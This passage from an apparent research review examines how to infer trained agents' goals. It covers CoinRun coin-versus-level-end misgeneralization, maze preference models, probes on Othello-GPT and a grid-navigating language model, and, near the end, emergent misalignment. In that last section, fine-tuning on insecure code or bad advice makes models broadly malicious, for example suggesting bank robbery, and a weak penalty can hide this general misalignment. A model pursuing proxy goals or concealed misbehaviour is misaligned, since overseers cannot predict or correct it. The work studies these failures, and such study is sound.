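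When Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help if its choice of action was uncertain, it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. They then tried an anomaly detector, which flags activations unlike those seen in training, on the network's penultimate layer. This worked about as well as asking at random, and they found no link between the requests and the appearance of the coin.

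Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the test levels to find out how much better a rule for when to use the expert's action could be. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's own action and the expert's. One helper took the screen as input. It chose the expert's action 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and chose the expert's action 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to do so near ledges, wherever the coin was. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

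The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The helper was trained to reach the coin, and a sizeable share of its training data had the coin on a ledge. Asking near ledges therefore worked well without any information about coins, and both helpers did far better than every earlier method. If the agent's activations encoded the coin faintly or awkwardly, training would have put little pressure on the helper to learn to read it. The two request rates also differ by more than a factor of two. This may be because coins tend to appear alongside certain scenery, but requests that vary with the coin's presence are poor evidence that the helper's input contains nothing about coins.

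The helper also received only one representation of the screen, apparently taken from near the network's output. By that stage a network has reduced the image to the information used to choose an action, and an agent that always moves right doesn't need information about the coin, though earlier layers could still encode it.

A direct test of whether an agent represents the coin would use pairs of screens that are identical except for the coin. A researcher would record the activations and train a probe for the coin at every layer, then score the probes on held-out levels. The same probes would have to fail on an untrained network of the same design, since even random layers preserve some information about the pixels. Probes require the researcher to name the concept in advance, but that is not a problem here because the concept is already known. No one appears to have published this test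 on an agent that ignores the coin.

### A coin detector that did not make the agent want coins

The best evidence that a CoinRun agent can represent the coin comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues. They recorded a network's activations on a few thousand screens and used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to rewrite them as sums of a few directions, which resemble a very small SAE dictionary. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image, one direction responded strongly to coins.

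They then measured how much each direction contributed to the critic's estimate by gradually raising the activations from zero to their actual values and adding up the effects. Coins usually raised the estimate. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, set off the coin detector, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

When other researchers ran the same network on levels with moved coins, the agent ran past them like the other agents, though someone who saw only the earlier results might conclude that it had coins as its goal. The researchers also repeated the search for directions on those levels and found coins spread over several directions, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. That result is hard to interpret because the two sets of levels came from slightly different versions of the game.

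Hilton and colleagues noticed a problem with their measurements that helps explain the mismatch. In training, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate needs to rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network can add 1% for each feature, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. The contributions of individual features are therefore ambiguous, much as the behaviour was.

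The coin direction also responded to a marker in the corner of the screen that turns white when the agent moves right at full speed. A researcher who labelled this dictionary entry "coin" would have missed that it also partly represents moving right, the rival goal.

To check whether the network uses its features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen direction. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. A prior based on whether a feature is present can therefore mislead, because a single direction may capture only part of what the network encodes about something. The researchers did not try the same edit on the coin direction, which would have shown whether any of the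 agent's behaviour depended on it.

The two studies examined different networks, layers and versions of the game. The simplest account that fits both results is that the network detects coins in its intermediate layers and discards most of this information before it chooses an action. Confirming this would require probing several layers of one agent.

In one maze agent, the representation of a possible target does affect behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese, and found channels in its network (sets of units that scan the image for the same pattern) that track where the cheese is. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went, which has not been shown for the coin direction. Brown and Young describe the circuits as motivational, and cite the work as evidence that researchers can infer an agent's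 values by means other than watching it.

### How much weight "get the coin" should receive

Suppose a presence-based prior treats all goals alike, except that it cuts a goal's weight to a thousandth if the network lacks the feature that goal requires. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the agent does not represent the coin, the prior odds of "get the coin" to "go to the end of the level" are 1 to 1,000. If the coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found is enough to count as the required feature, the odds are even. And if a network encodes the coin in its third layer but not in its penultimate one, the prior depends on which layer the researcher examines.

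These differences matter less once someone has moved the coin. With the probabilities used earlier for the CoinRun agent, 0.05 and 0.9, one run past a moved coin multiplies the odds against "get the coin" by 18. The odds become 18,000 to 1 or 18 to 1, depending on the prior, so that goal is unlikely in both cases. A prior is most useful before such a test is possible. A researcher who had found no trace of the coin in the layers that choose actions would have predicted the failure. A researcher who relied on the third layer would have been undecided, which is still better than assuming that the agent pursues what its designers rewarded.

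One game can't show that the presence rule works generally. A better test would compare agents that differ in how much they had to learn about coins. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. If probes on such agents detected the coin in the later layers only when the agents pursued it, the rule would have stronger support.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a reason to expect a threshold. If the intended goal and a substitute require different actions in a share α of training levels, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent if α is no larger than ε. In the standard version of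 CoinRun, α is zero, so training never penalises an agent for ignoring coins.

The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out any bias the network may have toward one goal over another. In grid worlds where the cheese is usually in a corner, their experiments did produce agents that headed for the corner. Training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust.

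### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level are separate, and the agent may have stopped tracking one of them. In a maze, an agent could find a red cross by its color, its shape, or both. Brown and Young's maze experiments measure how much agents rely on each feature.

Brown and Young's agents move through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. Another 190 agents, whose training included distractor objects that earned no points, brought the total to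 298.

For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The 24 possible objects make 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or had taken 200 steps.

Training had only taught the agents to find one object at a time, so nothing guaranteed that their choices between pairs would be consistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

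P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)).

No set of scores would fit an agent that tended to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases, averaged over all agents. That is good support for describing these agents as having goals, at least in mazes like those they trained in.

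The general preference for shape over colour did not hold for every object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Early goals also affected what agents valued after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red even more, and never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent that had started with the red cross. Following red already led it to the new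 goal, so there was less pressure to learn the shape.

### The latent policy gradient method

Brown and Young predict these preferences with *latent policy gradients*, a method that replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

A list φ of ten numbers marks an object's colour and shape, and a list w of ten describes the agent. The object's value to the agent is again v = φ·Sw, with only w changing during training. When the agent faces objects a and b, the model predicts that it will reach a first with probability

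exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The next step simulates training on a goal with features φ. If p = σ(v) is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the goal when it is the only object, the model adjusts w to increase

J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The term h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when p is one half. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets how strongly. The direction in which J increases fastest is

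∇J = (1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Every step therefore moves w along the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the steps shrink to zero as v approaches 1/τ. The simulation takes 100 steps for each stage of training. A second stage starts from the first stage's final w, which is how the model accounts for early values that persist. If training included a distractor, an extra term pushes w away from the distractor's features.

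Finally, the method adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error between the predicted choices and those of the real agents. S accounts for 55 of the 57 fitted numbers, because Brown and Young set every entry below its diagonal to zero.

The entries of SSᵀ measure how similar the features are, in the sense that training on one raises the value of another. If w starts at zero and training on φ runs to the end, an object with features φ′ has the value

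v(φ′) = (1/τ) (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ).

The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43. In the fitted SSᵀ, the entry for cross with itself is 8.88 and the one for red with itself is 4.52. After training on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red ring 0.35, so the model expects the agent to choose the blue cross 63% of the time when it reaches either. The entry for diamond with itself is only 3.50. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has a value of 0.60 and a red ring 0.68, and the preference tips slightly towards colour. (The fitted starting value of w is a little below zero, which changes these numbers somewhat.)

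Brown and Young compared the method with versions of it that leave something out, and with two descriptions fitted directly to each agent's choices. The error is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

| Way of predicting the choices | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training counts | 0.204 |
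| Training on one feature cannot affect another | 0.177 |
| The order of the stages is ignored | 0.153 |
| Full latent policy gradient model | 0.151 |
| Each agent's own value for each feature | 0.125 |
| Each agent's own score for each object | 0.092 |

The full model does well for its size. Its error rises only slightly, to 0.153, on training sequences held out of the fit, and is 0.185 when it predicts two-stage agents from one-stage agents alone. It identifies the preferred object in 88% of the clear cases, or 79% by a stricter measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

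The order of training contributes surprisingly little. Ignoring it raises the error only from 0.151 to 0.153, although individual agents showed clear effects of order. Brown and Young suspect that their model does not yet capture these effects fully. The result also suggests that training order by itself would be a weak basis for a prior that does not depend on the finished network.

The bottom two rows are relevant to the simplest feature-based prior, which treats a goal as a weighted sum of features. Even when each agent has its own value for every feature, the sum doesn't fully match its preferences, and a separate score for each object fits better. Some of that advantage may come from fitting noise, since scoring objects separately takes 7,152 numbers instead of 2,980. But some agents may also value particular combinations, such as red crosses, for more than their color and shape taken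 separately.

### From salience to prior odds

It is easy to turn S into a prior, though Brown and Young do not describe it as one. Suppose an agent trained on a red cross, and a researcher wants odds for "pursue crosses" against "pursue red things" before seeing the agent make any choices. If the researcher uses the diagonal entries of SSᵀ as weights, the odds are 8.88 to 4.52, or about 2 to 1 for crosses. For an agent trained on a red diamond, they are about 1.3 to 1 for red.

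These odds are modest, and a few informative choices by the agent would outweigh them. A presence-based prior would give even odds in both cases, because an agent that responds to both features must represent both. In CoinRun, by contrast, the presence rule could produce odds of a thousand to one from a disputed reading of a single layer. The two rules could be combined, using presence to determine which goals get more than a token weight and salience to divide the remaining weight among them. Data like Brown and Young's can settle how strongly that division should depend on salience.

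The diagonal entries are less reliable for features that were never part of a goal. Brown and Young call black the weakest feature, but their fitted value for the hollow diamond is slightly lower (1.45, compared with 1.59 for black). No agent was trained on a hollow diamond, so its value reflects only how agents with other goals treated it.

### Colour, shape and the red channel

Brown and Young chose the names "red" and "cross" themselves, and an earlier experiment shows how such names can mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's result.

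Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the size the agent sees made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

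The proposed explanation is that the agents were tracking red or green light rather than yellow itself. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green grid will be as attracted to a green line as to a yellow one, and will hardly notice a red line. Which grid an agent uses seems to be a matter of chance. The 100 agents tested on a black background differed in training only by the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. About half preferred the red line and half the green one.

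This is some of the best evidence for stating goals in a network's own features. A researcher who works with human concepts would consider "yellow things" and "lines", and might never think of "things that are bright in the green channel". In a dictionary with one entry for brightness in each channel, the green-channel goal needs one entry, while "yellow" needs at least two. The goal that is simpler in the network's terms would have predicted the behaviour with the green line. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the channels from the agents' choices without examining the agents' activations. Their explanation is also incomplete, because an agent's choice between the green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had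 also learned something about shape.

Brown and Young's design avoids part of this problem because their red, green and blue objects each use a single channel. It is less certain that their shape names match features the network uses. In the fitted SSᵀ, training on diamonds raises the value of circles (an entry of 1.28) and training on crosses lowers the value of rings (−1.46). This could happen if the network distinguished solid blobs from thin lines, or used some other property that several of the six shapes share, but nobody has checked. The model's fit also stops improving once w has eight numbers, so ten named features may be slightly more than the preferences require.

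Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and argue that the many related training sequences serve the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for estimating S, which describes what agents of this type tend to do, but it is less helpful for identifying one particular agent's goal, which can depend on the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. A prior based on the whole population would give that agent's goal very little weight.

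An individual agent's activations might predict its choices more accurately than S does. Brown and Young have released their code and data, so someone could test this by retraining their agents, measuring how strongly each network's later layers separate crosses from other shapes and red from other colours, and checking how well those measurements predict that agent's choices.

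## Probes on an Othello-playing model: the researcher's concepts and the model's

Researchers have looked inside Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, but not inside the maze agents that seemed to follow the red or green grid of the image. They found that Othello-GPT represents the board in slightly different terms from the ones most people would use. This difference is enough to reverse which of two goals counts as simpler.

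### Recovering the board from the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on lists of Othello moves, each written as a single token such as A4. They told it nothing about the board, the rules or the colours, and trained it to predict the next move, not to win. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 championship games. The random-games version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version whose training data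 excluded one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear patterns, had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

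The linear probes had learned very little about colour. Discs cover about 47% of the squares in this data, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 24% of squares.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the random-games network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The best accuracy was 99.6% with these labels, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels.

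A little algebra explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and no such sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the multiplication, so the nonlinear probes were probably doing a last step of the calculation themselves.

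*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a reason for the network to encode discs as "mine" and "theirs". The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which the opponent's, so this encoding lets one rule cover both players. Nanda and colleagues also found components of the network that attend only to the mover's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, and so switch between black's moves and white's at every step.

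Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that they had learned very similar board features. The features therefore don't seem to be specific to one network.

### Two vocabularies, opposite priors

The goals in this example are hypothetical, because Othello-GPT was not trained to win. Suppose someone trained it further to win games, but only as black. "Maximise black's discs" and "maximise the mover's discs" would explain its play equally well. The two goals predict different play only when the network plays white, because maximising black's discs would then mean trying to lose.

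If each vocabulary has four terms, naming one takes 2 bits. People would use "black", "white", "empty" and "black to move". The network's vocabulary has "mine", "theirs", "empty" and "black to move". Specifying a count of discs over the whole board adds the same number of bits in every case, so we can leave it out.

| Goal | In black and white | In mine and theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise black's discs | black: 2 bits | mine if black is to move, otherwise theirs: 6 bits |
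| Maximise the mover's discs | black if black is to move, otherwise white: 6 bits | mine: 2 bits |

The 4-bit difference makes the odds 16 to 1 in favour of black's discs in the human vocabulary, and 16 to 1 in favour of the mover's discs in the network's. Counting bits for the word "if" would widen both gaps. A researcher using the human vocabulary would expect the network to lose on purpose when it plays white, while one using the network's vocabulary would expect it to try to win. Seeing more games as black would not reduce their disagreement, because both goals predict the same play in those games.

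The size of the gap shouldn't be taken seriously. Nanda and colleagues' probes have separate directions for each square, so a more literal dictionary would have 64 entries each for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", plus one for the turn. Naming one of these 193 entries takes about 7.6 bits. The mover's goal would then need 64 entries and black's goal 129, a difference of more than 490 bits, and the prior would favor the mover's goal with near certainty.

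But there is some independent support for favouring the mover's discs over Black's. The sum of the 64 "mine" directions is a single direction, and activations along it should roughly track how many discs the mover has. Black's discs have no such direction, because calculating their number from these features also requires knowing whose turn it is. A prior that favours goals reachable by a small change to the weights would therefore also favour the mover's discs.

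All this depends on the network first learning to predict both players' moves. If it were trained only on black's turns from the start, "mine" and "black" would always coincide. Nothing in training would lead it to develop separate features for them, so a feature-based prior could not distinguish the two goals.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe direction is still partly a human concept, since people came up with both "black" and the better guess, "mine". A feature-based prior built from the 2022 probes would have used features for black and white, which the probes decoded with over 98% accuracy, and would have ranked the two goals in the wrong order. Sparse autoencoders avoid this particular problem because they need no labels.

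High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed a language model for parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The *selectivity* of a probe is

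accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second result is much weaker evidence about the language model, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

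Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on activations containing nothing that helps with random labels, but activations that identify each word clearly make any labelling of words easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that layers of the same network differ in how easy they make this memorisation.

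Another possibility is that the input already gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a *floor*, the best score that simple facts about the input can achieve without the network. For Othello, these facts include which squares players have used, who played there and how long ago, but not which discs have since changed colour. They predict about 80% of squares correctly under either set of labels. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, while the one for mine and theirs scored 99%. Garg then calculates how much of the available room above the floor a probe recovers:

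U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is 1 because the moves completely determine the board. U is 92% for the linear probe that labels discs "mine" or "theirs", and 45% for a nonlinear probe that labels them "black" or "white".

Other well-known results did worse on this test. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a language model's activations, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents the user internally. Garg predicted the same attributes about as well from the wording of the conversations (98% for age, the same as the probe). As Garg notes, the model may still have such a representation, but these probes can't establish that it does.

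### Steering Othello-GPT

Even a probe that passes these tests may have found information the network never uses. The usual check is *steering*, which means changing the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes as expected. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the change. It was 0.06 on another 1,000 positions unreachable in legal play. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 by simply adding a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction.

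This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. Steering worked about equally well with both kinds of probe, so the result doesn't show which concepts the network uses. The reason to favor "mine" and "theirs" is that a linear probe is enough to read them. The network's own components also start by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does, so they could use these features directly.

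The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Steering still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use several methods side by side. A researcher therefore can't assume that a feature that influences actions in one situation controls them in every other.

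The board representation also provides little evidence about the network's objective. Li and colleagues trained one version to imitate random legal moves and another to imitate experts, and both represent the board. The two differed in how the board affected their choices. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of each square and measured how far the probability of the preferred move fell. In the random-games network, almost only the squares that made the move legal mattered, while in the championship network many others mattered as well. They suggest that an experienced player could guess the first network's goal from maps of these effects alone. For a prior over goals, this kind of measurement is more useful than probe accuracy because it ranks features by their effect on what the network does.

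### A language model finding its way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies probes to a model that has been given a goal. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The researchers used a probe to predict what a cell contained from its coordinates and the activations of a middle layer.

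A probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7% accuracy on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe's maps often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its top prediction was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even in the largest grids.

The researchers' linear probe could not have worked with any encoding, so the gap between the two probes, which they take as evidence that the encoding is nonlinear, doesn't support that conclusion. The linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates. Only the coordinate score changes from cell to cell, so the probe would rank the cells in the same order for every grid, wherever the goal was. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by giving each square its own weights. A fair test of the grid agent would do the same and also try other labels, such as the goal's position relative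 to the agent.

The researchers judged the agent's moves against the agent's own map of the grid. They decoded this map by taking the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from the probe's output, then worked out the best moves on it. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

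That is plausible, but the evidence for it is only moderate. Where there are few walls, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some of its mistakes would count as optimal by chance even on a wrong map. The real grid also accounted for more of the agent's moves, about 87% on average, than the decoded map did. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates can also make more moves count as optimal.

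They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. Its best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about the task and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A baseline like Garg's would be harder to beat than guessing, since a simple rule such as "keep going the same way" would often be right.

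Steering mostly failed. Replacing activations changed the agent's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, at either the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the action. Replacing them in a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no measurable effect, even though the map can be read there. The evidence that the agent uses the map is therefore much weaker than for Othello-GPT.

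In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square", the agent's only instruction, is therefore an incomplete description of what it pursues. A prior over the agent's goals that accounted for salience could have given keys some weight in advance.

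### Whether goals are internal states

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will find goals inside a network. They argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways, so there may be no internal pattern that marks it. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

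The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks lead to different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference. The probes failed to extract it, which Rajcic and Søgaard admit may be a limitation of the probes. The linear probes for black and white also failed on the Othello model, even though it turned out to encode the board almost perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard's probes also took weights as input, whereas a feature-based prior uses activations, which researchers can compare across inputs within a single network.

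Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They would still say that it is directed towards cheese. A feature-based prior would favour "something yellow", and the two descriptions predict different behaviour if someone puts a yellow sponge in the maze. A researcher who wants to know what a network will do in new situations therefore has a reason to look at its internal features, whichever description deserves to be called the goal.

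A study of mice that they cite raises a harder problem for the prior. The researchers found brain cells that track how far a mouse has progressed through a task, whatever the task's goal. If networks work the same way, a dictionary might contain an entry for "nearly finished" but none for the network's goal, much as a CoinRun agent's dictionary might have no entry for moving right.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. Simulations are useful, but they only provide more behaviour, so researchers still need a prior.

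Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that looking inside a system is worthwhile, but that researchers should look for *propositional attitudes* as well as concepts. These are attitudes such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. They matter because a system that represents a war might be predicting it or aiming for it. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgements. He doesn't require the system to have a mind. In his loose sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

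Chalmers uses Othello-GPT as an example of probes successfully finding belief-like states. They can do this because a researcher can check which discs are on the board and train the probe on the answers. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about the system's goals, which is what the researcher wants to find out. He also notes that it is unclear whether sparse autoencoders capture goals.

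He also points out that a list of active concepts loses the structure of a thought. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The simplest feature-based prior has a similar weakness, since a weighted sum of "red" and "cross" scores a red cross the same as a red ring next to a blue cross. A richer goal language could encode which features belong together, but this would take extra bits.

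Chalmers replies to the argument from the environment that researchers can either include facts about the surroundings in their interpretation or limit themselves to content that depends only on the system's internal state. When the aim is to explain what a system does, "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water" with little loss. Replacing "cheese" with "something yellow" in a feature-based prior is much the same choice.

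Chalmers describes a principle, shared by many theories of mind, that a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The grid study applies this principle by judging moves against the decoded map. The principle also suggests how steering could separate beliefs from goals. When Li and colleagues changed a disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so the change affected its representation of the game but not its objective. If the objective were changed instead, the probes should decode the same board, but the network should choose different moves on it.

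## Why fine-tuned language models learn general rather than narrow misbehaviour

Othello-GPT's activations contain a lot of information about the board but little about the network's goals. *Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a small dataset, allows a more direct test. The model already has a great many concepts, and researchers can see which new disposition it acquires when several would fit the data.

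### A result that experts did not predict

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned.

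Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. The survey in effect tested the experts' own priors. "Write insecure code" and "misbehave in general" both fit the training data, just as "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" both did in CoinRun, and the experts gave too little weight to "misbehave in general".

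People put insecure code, medical malpractice and praise for dictators in separate categories, so a tendency towards all of them looks like a long and arbitrary list. The network seems to group them together. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that people use different concepts to describe the training task and its effect, so neither set of concepts may match what changed inside the model. People's sense of which behaviours go together led them to the wrong prediction, but a human-concept prior based on the length of English phrases could have made the right one, because English has the word "evil", and "be evil" is shorter than "be evil when writing code".

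### Forcing the model to stay narrow

In a talk on their work, also called *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) described datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote the questions, with a subtly harmful answer and a good answer to each. The researchers fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then had another language model grade their answers to eight open-ended questions. Every model they tested became emergently misaligned.

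The team trained an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misbehaviour to medicine. The model was still generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was harmful. General misalignment disappeared when the team diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

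The team succeeded with a penalty on changes in other domains. They rewrote the medical examples as similar ones about subjects such as finance, and trained the model to minimise

L = L_medical + λ · KL(fine-tuned model, original model).

L_medical is the *cross-entropy loss* on the bad medical advice, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words in the training answers. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on the other subjects differ from the original model's, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model could look equally narrow, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment that the penalty had only suppressed.

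The penalty's effect depends on which data it is computed on. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed a similar penalty on the harmful training examples themselves. It stopped the general misbehaviour but also kept the models from learning the narrow kind. The narrow solution exists, but models learn it only when training explicitly specifies where the behaviour should stop.

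### Efficiency and stability

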